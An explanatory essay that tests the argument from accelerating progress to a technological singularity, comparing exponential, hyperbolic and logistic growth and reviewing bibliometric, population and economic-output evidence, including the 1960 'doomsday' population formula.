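# The exponential growth of knowledge and technology, and whether it can be extrapolated past human comprehension

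## The argument and its premises

Proponents of the argument from accelerating progress hold that human knowledge and technology have grown exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. They infer that the next hundred years will bring far more change than the last hundred did, and that along the way people will build machines that think better than people do. Writers in this tradition call that point the technological singularity, or the singularity. Some of them use the growth curve to forecast what comes after it, while others think such forecasts are impossible.

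Most people encounter the argument as a story. In *The AI Revolution*, an essay for the blog *Wait But Why*, Urban (2015) imagines a man from 1750 who travels to 2015 and finds it so strange that he might die of shock. The argument then runs roughly as follows. Nobody in 1750 could have made sense of a smartphone or general relativity. Knowledge has grown exponentially ever since, so the next change of that size will take much less time. Machines will soon do the research themselves, and do it better than people. People alive today would therefore understand their grandchildren's world no better than the man from 1750 understands ours, and probably less well.

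A lot happens in those few sentences. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Knowledge and technology form a quantity. They have a size at each date, so it makes sense to say that they doubled.
2. That quantity has grown exponentially or faster.
3. Whatever drove the growth so far will continue to drive it.
4. An observer in 1750 could not have comprehended the present.
5. The growth will soon pass through superintelligence, which humans cannot comprehend.

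Superintelligence here means a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such a system would have to excel, and does not specify what it would run on. Extrapolation means extending a pattern found in past data to dates for which there are no data. Premise 2 is about the past record, and premise 3 is the justification for extrapolating from that record to a forecast.

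Different writers contributed the parts of the argument. Ulam (1958), in a tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. A machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge added the claim that what follows is unknowable, first in a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, and then at a NASA symposium in *The Coming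 Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The symposium paper also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Vinge took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added numerical trends. After his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) presented acceleration as a general law of evolution and technology, and *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) made the full case. Urban's essay retold it for a general audience ten years later.

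### Three curves

"Exponentially or faster" leaves room for very different futures, so it helps to have the formulas at hand.

Exponential growth follows x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/D), where x₀ is the starting value and D is the doubling time. If knowledge doubles every 20 years, it doubles five times in a century and grows by a factor of 2^5 = 32. It grows by another factor of 32 in the next century. The growth rate stays at about 3.5 per cent a year, however much knowledge accumulates.

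In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The formula is x(t) = C/(T − t), where C sets the units and T is a fixed date. If T is 2050, x doubles from C/100 in 1950 to C/50 in 2000, which takes 50 years. The next doubling takes 25 years and ends in 2025, and the one after takes 12.5 years and ends in mid-2037. The growth rate is 1/(T − t), or 1 per cent a year in 1950, 2 per cent in 2000 and 4 per cent in 2025. Since 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … adds up to exactly 100, infinitely many doublings fit into the century before 2050, when the formula divides by zero.

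Logistic growth, also called S-shaped growth, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The formula is x(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date at which the quantity reaches half of K. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so x grows almost exponentially at rate r. Long after t₀, that term is close to zero, so x is just under K.

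All three curves start at 1 in 1950 in the table below. The exponential doubles every 20 years, and the hyperbola has T = 2050. The logistic curve has an early doubling time of 20 years, a midpoint in 2050 and a ceiling of 33.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1970 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 4 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 8 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| 2030 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
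| 2049 | 31 | 100 | 16 |
| 2070 | 64 | no value | 22 |

In 1990 the logistic curve is only 8 per cent below the exponential, a gap too small to show up in any rough measure of knowledge. By 2070 the exponential is almost three times as high. The hyperbola stays below the exponential until 2046, then rises steeply above it in the last four years. Someone who knew only the early values, with the usual errors in the data, would have little basis for choosing between the later ones.

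Kurzweil's parable for exponential growth fits the logistic curve better. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 per cent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it. The story illustrates how suddenly exponential growth takes off, as Kurzweil intends, but the growth then stops because the lake is full. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology reaches such a limit, but he expects a new method to take over each time an old one runs out. Premise 3 in effect assumes that there will always be a new method.

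An exponential function has no mathematical singularity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) contrasts the hyperbolic function 1/(1 − t), which has a singularity at t = 1, where its slope ceases to be finite, with the exponential function 2^t, which has a finite value and slope at every date. Walsh, a computer scientist, calls this a quibble, and Kurzweil does not contest it. He writes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture" and that there only appears to be a break from a limited human standpoint. Kurzweil also finds "double" exponential growth in computing, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially. That curve is far steeper, but it also has a finite value at every date.

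An exponential curve has no special date, although Kurzweil places the present near the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. Shifting a curve that doubles every 20 years by two decades only halves or doubles its height. The bend's apparent position depends on the scale of the vertical axis. A plot of 1950 to 2050, with the axis scaled to fit, shows the bend towards the right-hand side, and so does a plot of 1750 to 1850.

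A special date, if there is one, must therefore come from truly hyperbolic growth or from an event, and Vinge means an event. He took the word "singularity" from black holes, where it refers to a failure of prediction as much as to an infinity. An essay at the Long Now Foundation cites the physicist Stephen Hawking for the point that at such a singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge's singularity could happen on any of the three curves, if the curve reaches superintelligence before it flattens.

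### Two conclusions that exclude each other

Grant all five premises, and people still draw two conclusions from them that cannot both be true.

The trend conclusion is that the curve shows how far ahead of the present the future will be. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will hold about 20,000 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000, or roughly a thousand times as much as the twentieth century held. Crediting each decade with the speed it reaches at its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the speed rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. Kurzweil claims only an order of magnitude, so this difference doesn't affect his claim. But if the rate of progress doubles every 20 years rather than every ten, the smooth total falls to about 900 years. These estimates all depend on the assumed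 doubling time and are only as reliable as the evidence for it.

The horizon conclusion is that nobody can forecast anything useful past the arrival of superintelligence. Vinge calls this a point where "our models must be discarded". In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he said more strongly that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He also extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. This is consistent with the horizon conclusion because he extends the trend only as far as the event itself.

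Kurzweil makes a quantitative forecast for a date well past the supposed horizon, knowing that this is disputed. He writes that by the end of this century, the nonbiological part of our civilisation's intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. His first book, from the 1980s, ended with machine intelligence because he found it difficult to look further. In 2005 he still called it difficult, "although not impossible". He thinks humans can reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life beyond the horizon.

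In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, complained that the discussion was muddled and sorted it into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. Kurzweil's school holds that change accelerates (core) and that it follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions (strong). Vinge's holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future much stranger than gadgets could (core) and that it is therefore absolutely unpredictable (strong). Good's, to which Yudkowsky belongs, holds that intelligence can improve intelligence (core) and that the resulting cycle will run away at the speed of electronics (strong). The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, beyond smarter-than-human AI to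 2099 means trying to predict what a superhuman mind will do, which Vinge's strong claim rules out. On Good's view, the forecast is also too slow, because the trend comes from a period in which humans did the designing.

This last objection concerns a tension between premises 3 and 5. The argument depends on the drivers of growth continuing, but it also implies that the most important of them, human researchers, will soon be replaceable. Critics say that progress must slow once it becomes too fast for humans to follow, and Kurzweil replies that the shift to machine intelligence will let the acceleration continue. This answers the worry that human brains are a bottleneck, but it does not show that the doubling time will stay the same after the shift. Machines might shorten it a great deal or run into new obstacles. A curve fitted to the work of humans cannot show which will happen, so applying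 the same formula to both periods assumes premise 3 without supporting it.

One can defend weaker versions of the argument. Perhaps some quantities are predictable even though their uses are not. A forecaster might correctly predict the price of computation in 2060 and have no idea what anyone will compute. A claim like "change will probably speed up, and much of it will surprise us" is consistent, and it is close to what the core claims amount to together. But it supports neither of the conclusions that made the argument famous, 20,000 years of progress and a point beyond which the future cannot be foreseen.

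The two strong conclusions also rest on different premises, so they can fail separately. The trend conclusion needs premises 1 to 3, and premise 3 must hold both before and after superintelligence. The example of the man from 1750 adds only a sense of scale. The horizon conclusion strictly needs only premise 5. Exponential growth affects only how soon the horizon arrives, and if progress turned out to be linear, the horizon would be further off. Premise 4 supports premise 5 by analogy, but the analogy works only if "comprehend" means the same in both, which is not obvious. The observer from 1750 lacks two and a half centuries of learning but has the same kind of brain as the people he is trying to understand, whereas premise 5 is about minds of a different kind.

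The shape of the curve depends on Premise 1, though it looks like the most harmless of the five. Walsh points out that growth in intelligence is exponential only relative to a scale; on a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the same growth is a straight line. This matters little for transistors, which are a natural thing to count. But Kurzweil includes "the amount of human knowledge" among the measures that grow exponentially, and there the choice of unit is much less clear. If knowledge is measured in doublings, progress has been steady, because the century that multiplied knowledge by 32 added five units, as did the century before it at the same doubling time.

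## What is counted when knowledge is said to grow

The choice of unit matters because several different quantities are called knowledge. Four are common in claims about its growth: the number of publications and patents, the volume of stored data, the number of important findings, and what people can do with what they know.

One of these measures can double while another stays the same. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a small change to an alloy makes it more resistant to fatigue. The researchers double their publications by splitting the result into two papers, and double their stored data by copying the measurements to a second server. They still have only one finding, and aircraft are no safer until a manufacturer uses the alloy. Putting a finding to use can take a long time. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit cured scurvy, but the Royal Navy did not routinely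 issue lemon juice to its crews until 1795.

Most of the measured evidence for exponential growth in knowledge concerns publications.

### Counting papers

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, turned counting papers into a method. While teaching mathematics in Singapore in the late 1940s, he kept the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in his bedroom while builders finished a new library. According to Keats (2019) in *The Science of Science*, Price stacked the volumes by decade and noticed that their heights rose exponentially.

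In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), Price then tested the idea on two bibliographies. The total number of entries in *Physics Abstracts* doubled every ten or eleven years. The total number of papers on determinants and matrices doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 to about 1880, then grew linearly. Price suggested that a field grows exponentially while each discovery opens up new territory, and linearly once the research front has moved elsewhere and the remaining workers are consolidating what is known. *Science Since Babylon* (1961) charted the growth of science as a whole. *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) argued that exponential growth had to level off into an S-curve, since otherwise there would eventually be more scientists than people.

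Price warned in 1951 that it is easier to make a measurement than to find out what one has measured, and his own data illustrate this. An exponential curve fitted the growth of *Physics Abstracts* very closely between 1920 and 1937, and he concluded that outstanding advances by individuals do not noticeably affect the growth of the literature. Physicists created quantum mechanics in the middle of that period without noticeably changing the curve, so the curve cannot be a count of scientific revolutions.

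Later researchers had far more data, and their results depend heavily on how they counted. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, had no database that covered the early centuries, so they worked backwards from citations. They sorted the 755 million references in 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 by the year of the cited work. Then they fitted a series of exponentials, estimating from the data the dates when the growth rate changed. The best fit put these changes at 1753 and 1926. The number of cited works per year grew by 0.45 per cent annually before 1753 (doubling every 156 years), 2.35 per cent from 1753 to 1926 (every 30 years) and 8.13 per cent from 1926 to 2000 (every 9 years).

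The break in 1753 depends on which data are used, though it fits the story of the man from 1750. When Bornmann and Mutz used only the references in papers from 2012, the break moved to 1739, and for the natural sciences alone it fell in 1718. The growth rates are doubtful too. Scientists cite recent work more than old work, so the method undercounts early publications and exaggerates the growth since. A direct count of papers in the same database shows an increase of only 2.96 per cent a year between 1980 and 2012. Even a direct count depends partly on which journals the database covers. Bornmann and Mutz cite an analysis of the years 2000 to 2008, when the number of articles rose by 34 per cent. Only about half of that rise came from the growth of science, and the rest came from the provider's decision to cover more journals.

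Newer databases include older publications, so a second study could count them directly. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases, one of which reaches back to 1665, and estimated the missing early years of the others statistically. They counted cumulative totals, meaning everything published up to a given year. The total grew by 4.10 per cent a year, with a doubling time of 17.3 years. They also found that the rate varied between periods:

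| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The break near 1750 no longer appears. The literature grew faster during the Industrial Revolution than it has since 1952, so the doubling time has not kept shrinking as it would in hyperbolic growth. For publications as a whole, a single exponential fits better than a single logistic curve, so Price's ceiling had not appeared by 2018, when the data end.

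At 4.10 per cent a year, the total doubles sixteen times between 1750 and 2026, a 65,536-fold increase. Applying the four rates in sequence gives an increase of 125,000- to 150,000-fold, depending on where the first break is placed. Even with the smaller estimate, the question is what else has grown 65,000-fold since 1750.

At least for the twentieth century, the number of papers published is probably a better measure of how many researchers there were than of how much they knew. Price thought that the amount published in a year was roughly proportional to the number of researchers, and Bornmann and colleagues cite later evidence for this. Fanelli and Larivière (2016) followed the careers of more than 40,000 scientists who first published between 1900 and 1998. Each scientist's name appeared on more papers over time, but the papers also had more authors. Adjusted for co-authorship, output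 per scientist had not risen overall and had mostly fallen.

Language models are now weakening even that connection. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of AI assistance in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Authors who started using the tools then posted about a third more papers in some fields and over half more in others. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, describe one kind of paper that can contribute to such an increase. They counted papers that use a large American health survey to link a single factor to a single disease. About four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 by early October. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools helped to produce them, and found that many of the reported links were no longer statistically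 significant after correcting for the number of links tested. Faster growth in publications in the 2020s is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is growing faster.

### Doubling every twelve hours

The most widely circulated doubling times come from elsewhere. *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours* (2014), an Industry Tap article reposted by the futurist Gerd Leonhard, attributes a "Knowledge Doubling Curve" to the architect and inventor Buckminster Fuller. According to the article, human knowledge doubled about every century until 1900, was doubling every 25 years by the end of the Second World War, and now doubles every 13 months on average. The article adds that IBM expects the internet of things to reduce this to 12 hours.

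People also credit Fuller with a different series, in which knowledge doubled between AD 1 and 1500, again by 1750 and again by 1900. The two versions are incompatible, since a doubling every century would give more than one doubling between 1500 and 1750. The blog Overweening Generalist, in *Robert Anton Wilson's "Jumping Jesus Phenomenon"* (2016), traces this second series instead to the economist Georges Anderla, who wrote a study for the OECD in 1973. Alvin Silverstein retold it in a 1979 book on human immortality, and the novelist Robert Anton Wilson made it popular in *Right Where You Are Sitting Now*, where he named the unit of knowledge the "jesus" after Jesus, who was born at the start of the series. The series continues with doublings in 1950, 1960, 1967 and 1973, which bring the total to 128 units.

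Silverstein begins with "Let us assume" and starts from "an arbitrary single unit of knowledge" in AD 1. He cites no count of anything to support the doublings before 1900. In his series, knowledge doubles once between 1750 and 1900. At the rates Bornmann and colleagues found, the published literature grew about 500-fold over the same period. Knowledge may have grown that much more slowly than the literature, but showing this would require a measure of knowledge, which the series lacks.

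Fuller did chart something countable. *Profile of the Industrial Revolution*, an essay in the collection of the Hong Kong museum M+, concerns the rate at which people acquired the 92 chemical elements. The number of elements acquired is a poor stand-in for knowledge in general, because a count that starts at one and stops at 92 can double only six times.

The claim about hours probably started with IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a paper that promoted the company's data-storage services. It projected, without giving a source or method, that within four years "the world's information base will be doubling in size every 11 hours". That rate, about 800 doublings a year, could not have lasted. Starting from a single bit, the number of bits would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80, in about four months.

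The IBM figure can be compared with estimates from the research firm IDC. According to Scientific American's *Data Points*, IDC estimated that the world created, captured and copied 161 exabytes of data in 2006 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). ITPro's *The 'digital universe' shows explosive growth* gives a later IDC estimate of almost 60 per cent growth a year. EMC (2011), the storage company that sponsored the research, announced IDC's figure for 2011, which was 1.8 zettabytes, or 1,800 exabytes. The volume thus grew elevenfold between 2006 and 2011, doubling about every 17 months. The IBM figure was more than a thousand times too fast. The Industry Tap article also used "knowledge" in place of "information".

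Even good estimates of data volume are a very poor measure of knowledge, because they include every copied film and duplicate email. Around 2000, printed documents of all kinds made up about 0.003 per cent of the new information produced each year, so the scientific literature could have doubled without visibly changing the total.

Counting volumes on shelves avoids this problem but misses what is published online. In 1944 the librarian Fremont Rider calculated that American research libraries were doubling in size every sixteen years. At that rate, Yale would have some 200 million volumes on 6,000 miles of shelves by 2040, according to Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013). Yale's library now has roughly 15 million. Much of what Rider expected to see on its shelves is online, so the shortfall is better evidence of a shift away from print than of a slowdown in scholarship.

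Other doubling times have even less support. Bill Clinton said in at least two speeches that human knowledge doubles every five years, but he cited no source, according to the blog Newsfan (2007). Doubling times published in late 1997 and early 1998 alone range from two to about thirty years.

### Counting what matters

Most papers add little, so perhaps one should count only the important ones. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher suggested in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that important knowledge grows with the logarithm of the size of the literature, and he developed the idea in *Epistemetrics* (2006).

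If each new publication adds important knowledge in inverse proportion to the size of the existing literature, then dK/dL = c/L, where K is the amount of important knowledge, L is the size of the literature and c is a constant. Integrating gives K = c · ln L plus a constant. If the literature grows exponentially, as L = L₀ · 2^(t/D), where L₀ is its initial size and D its doubling time, then K = c · ln L₀ + (c · ln 2/D) · t plus the same constant, so knowledge grows linearly with time. Every doubling of the literature adds the same amount of knowledge. The sixteen doublings since 1750 would therefore have added equal amounts, even though the latest took as many publications as all of earlier history.

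If Rescher is right, there is a reason to prefer the logarithmic scale that Walsh mentioned, and exponential growth in papers corresponds to steady progress in knowledge. But his rule depends on what counts as "important". Rescher allowed for several grades of quality, and in the lower grades the number of findings grows as a power of the size of the literature, such as its square root. If the literature grows 65,536-fold in 276 years, its square root grows 256-fold, which is still exponential growth but with a longer doubling time of 34.5 years. Growth becomes linear only for first-rate findings. Rescher also assumes that findings crowd each other out. Where an old finding makes new ones more valuable, as the structure of DNA did for much of later biology, returns need not fall so fast.

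Wang, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge does not explode but increases linearly over time*, tried to measure the content of the literature without grading papers by hand. They treated publications as points in a network and citations as the links between them. Their index measures how much this network reduces uncertainty, compared with the same publications in isolation. Across 213 million papers, the index rose almost in a straight line while the number of papers rose exponentially. It also rose in a straight line for 7.6 million American patents. About 9 per cent of the publications accounted for 91 per cent of the index. The team kept the main conclusion in a later version, *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024).

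This supports Rescher less strongly than it appears to. The publication data begin in 1800 and the patent data in 1976, but early citations were so sparse that the team could calculate the index only from 1920 for papers and from 2000 for patents. Over twenty years, a slow exponential is hard to tell from a straight line. Many fields also switched from one constant rate to another at certain points, and a series of increasingly steep straight segments would amount to acceleration. The physicist Xiangyi Meng, who was not involved in the work, suggested in Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024) that growth might follow a polynomial that is only nearly linear.

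A more troubling result comes from random networks, which are artificial networks whose links follow simple statistical rules. When Wang and colleagues applied their index to three types, it again rose linearly in two of them as the number of points grew exponentially. They take this as a sign that the pattern is universal, but these networks contain no knowledge, so the straight line for real papers may only reflect how citation networks grow, whatever the papers are about. The team also looked at how long mathematicians take to prove conjectures and found no significant change in sixty years. This does not settle the matter either, because a constant time per proof is compatible with any number of proofs per year.

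One can also look for findings that displaced earlier work. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, applied a measure called the CD index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. If later authors cite a paper without also citing the works in its reference list, the paper scores close to 1 and counts as disruptive, because it seems to have made its predecessors unnecessary. If they always cite it together with those works, it scores close to −1 and counts as consolidating. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive papers per year, however, stayed about the same, which matches the constant number of first-rate papers per year that Rescher's rule predicts.

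Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that the decline mostly reflects bad records. When a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing both it and its references, so it automatically gets the maximum score of 1. Many of these papers do have references that the database missed, and such gaps are more common in older records. Holst and colleagues found that most of the decline disappears when papers with no recorded references are removed. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, pointed to another distortion. Reference lists have grown longer, which makes later papers more likely to cite both a paper and its sources, even if the science has not changed.

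Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They report that a significant decline remains even with their critics' preferred data and with the suspect papers left out. They also object that this dataset has nearly three times as many papers without references as their own. Some decline probably survives the criticism, but its size is uncertain, and premise 2 depends on its size. If average disruptiveness has fallen steeply, the number of disruptive papers per year could have stayed flat while the literature grew rapidly. If the average has barely moved, disruptive papers have multiplied along with all the others, and important findings may have grown exponentially after all. Meng's argument that falling disruptiveness must mean slower growth in knowledge also depends on how large the decline is. Economists who compare research effort with its results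 do find falling returns, but they use different data.

### What people can do

Capabilities are a more visible sign of growing knowledge than citations, but some have changed surprisingly little in numerical terms since 1750. Life expectancy at birth in England has roughly doubled, from under 40 years to about 80. An acre of English wheat yields perhaps six times as much. The number of known chemical elements has risen from about 15 to 118. An airliner is around a hundred times as fast as a stagecoach.

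None of this comes near a factor of 65,000, but other capabilities have grown by far more. A letter from London to Boston took weeks, while an email takes less than a second, so the delay has shrunk by a factor of millions. A cheap laptop does more arithmetic in a second than a clerk could do in a working lifetime. Nearly all the enormous factors come from handling information, which is also where Kurzweil finds his most striking curves. Progress therefore looks explosive when measured by computing, but modest when measured by longevity or harvests.

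Averaging these factors does not help unless one knows how much weight to give each. A millionfold improvement in the speed of letters is presumably not worth half a million doublings of the human lifespan, but the list provides no way to compare the two. Economists take the weights from prices, which is one reason the longest numerical records of human progress measure economic output instead of knowledge.

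## Whether the long-run record is exponential

The record of world population is even longer than the record of output. Population and knowledge affect each other, since better technology feeds more people and more people make more inventions. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. They concluded that if growth continued as before, the number of people would approach infinity on the date in the title. That date has passed, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gives the actual population as around 8.3 billion.

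### The formula for doomsday

The paper starts from dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is their growth rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Ecologists often let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, which gives a logistic curve. That curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles, but von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans were different because they communicate. People can form coalitions against hunger and disease, so that the species resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition may play better. The growth rate should then rise with population, as a = a₀ · N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants, and the solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

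Fitting this to 24 published estimates, from the time of Christ almost to 1958, gave t₀ = 2026.87, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.99:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

With k so close to 1, this is nearly a plain hyperbola, on which twice as many people grow twice as fast.

The decimal .87 does fall on 13 November, but the fit had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and his co-authors were more serious about the formula's record. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards for fun, which gives 200,000 people a million years ago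 and a single person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The table compares the formula with the record, in billions of people. Up to 1800, the last column shows the range in the US Census Bureau's collection of historical estimates. The later figures are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17–0.40 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.25–0.35 |
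| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43–0.54 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.81–1.13 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Even with t₀ at the late end of its margin of error and the other constants unchanged, the forecast for 2020 is almost 15 billion people, which is still too high.

For more than thirty years, though, the formula's predictions looked too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. World population growth had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year, when the formula called for only about 1.5 per cent. Growth then slowed while the formula's rate kept rising, but the population stayed ahead until the mid-1990s, so the total alone did not show that the underlying trend had broken three decades earlier.

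Falling mortality, especially among children, had driven much of the acceleration. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that this could not continue at the same pace once few children died. Parents also began to want smaller families, and people almost everywhere now say in surveys that they would like about two children. The 1960 paper had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to just over two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

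### What the critics got right

Letters to *Science* called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) recounts demographers' objection that a population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time.

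The critics were right that the formula had to fail, but Dorn was wrong about how soon. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes a retrospective essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who notes that hyperbolic growth outperformed conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists titles from the later debate, including *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). A physical limit on doubling times rules out an infinite population, but we can't tell from that limit whether a curve will go wrong after five years or fifty.

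Von Foerster probably never believed in the date. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported this within weeks of the paper's publication. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) that it was partly meant to show how hopeless it is to assume that a self-regulating system will keep its past pattern. The paper is therefore a poor example of a foolish prophecy, but the lesson for premise 3 still holds, since a fit over two millennia with a plausible mechanism behind it failed because the mechanism changed.

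### How uncertain the early figures are

The fit was also less impressive than it looked, because the population figures it matched were one particular set of guesses. The paper reports a typical deviation of about 7 per cent from its data, but modern estimates of the population in AD 1 differ by more than a factor of two, and the curve's value for that year lies well below all of them. Estimates for 10,000 BC range from one million to ten million. The extremes in the table would allow the population to have doubled between AD 1 and 1000, or to have fallen by more than a third.

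The hyperbola fits a shorter period much better. Ediev finds that it fits extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the record from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first, with a time constant of about 3,000 years, or a doubling roughly every 2,100 years. Growth then gradually sped up and became hyperbolic around 1700, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. So the pattern that von Foerster and his colleagues traced back to the time of Christ may have lasted less than three centuries.

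Figures for early world output are less reliable than those for population, because they are the product of an uncertain population and an even more uncertain income per person. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose series much later work relies on, assumed a subsistence income of about $400 a year, in 1990 prices, for many regions in the distant past. The output series before about 1500 is therefore largely the population series multiplied by a constant, so agreement between the two adds little evidence.

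Even so, the uncertainty is too small to save a single exponential. Maddison (2001), in *The World Economy*, gives these growth rates for world output:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 75 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.85% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.91% | 14 years |
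| 1973–1998 | 3.01% | 23 years |

If growth were exponential, the doubling time would be the same in every row of the table. Output roughly doubled in the five centuries before 1500, but at the post-1973 rate it would have grown more than two-millionfold. No plausible error in the medieval figures could explain that difference. Growth has not accelerated steadily either. It slowed between the world wars and again after 1973, and has stayed at roughly 3 per cent since.

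### Growth that feeds on its own size

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offers an explanation for the long acceleration. Once one person has invented something, everyone can use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population improves its technology faster. Kremer combines this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence.

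In the simplest version, output is A · p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population and α is below 1 because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the last. Income per head is then A · p^(α−1). If this income always returns to the same subsistence level, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If technology grows at the rate g · p, where g is the inventiveness of one person, population grows at the rate g · p/(1 − α). This rate is proportional to the population itself, so population follows a hyperbola.

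Kremer tested this on estimates reaching back to one million BC. He found that the population growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The 1960 formula implies nearly the same figure, 0.53 points per billion at a population of three billion. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both fits use overlapping estimates and depend heavily on the last few centuries.

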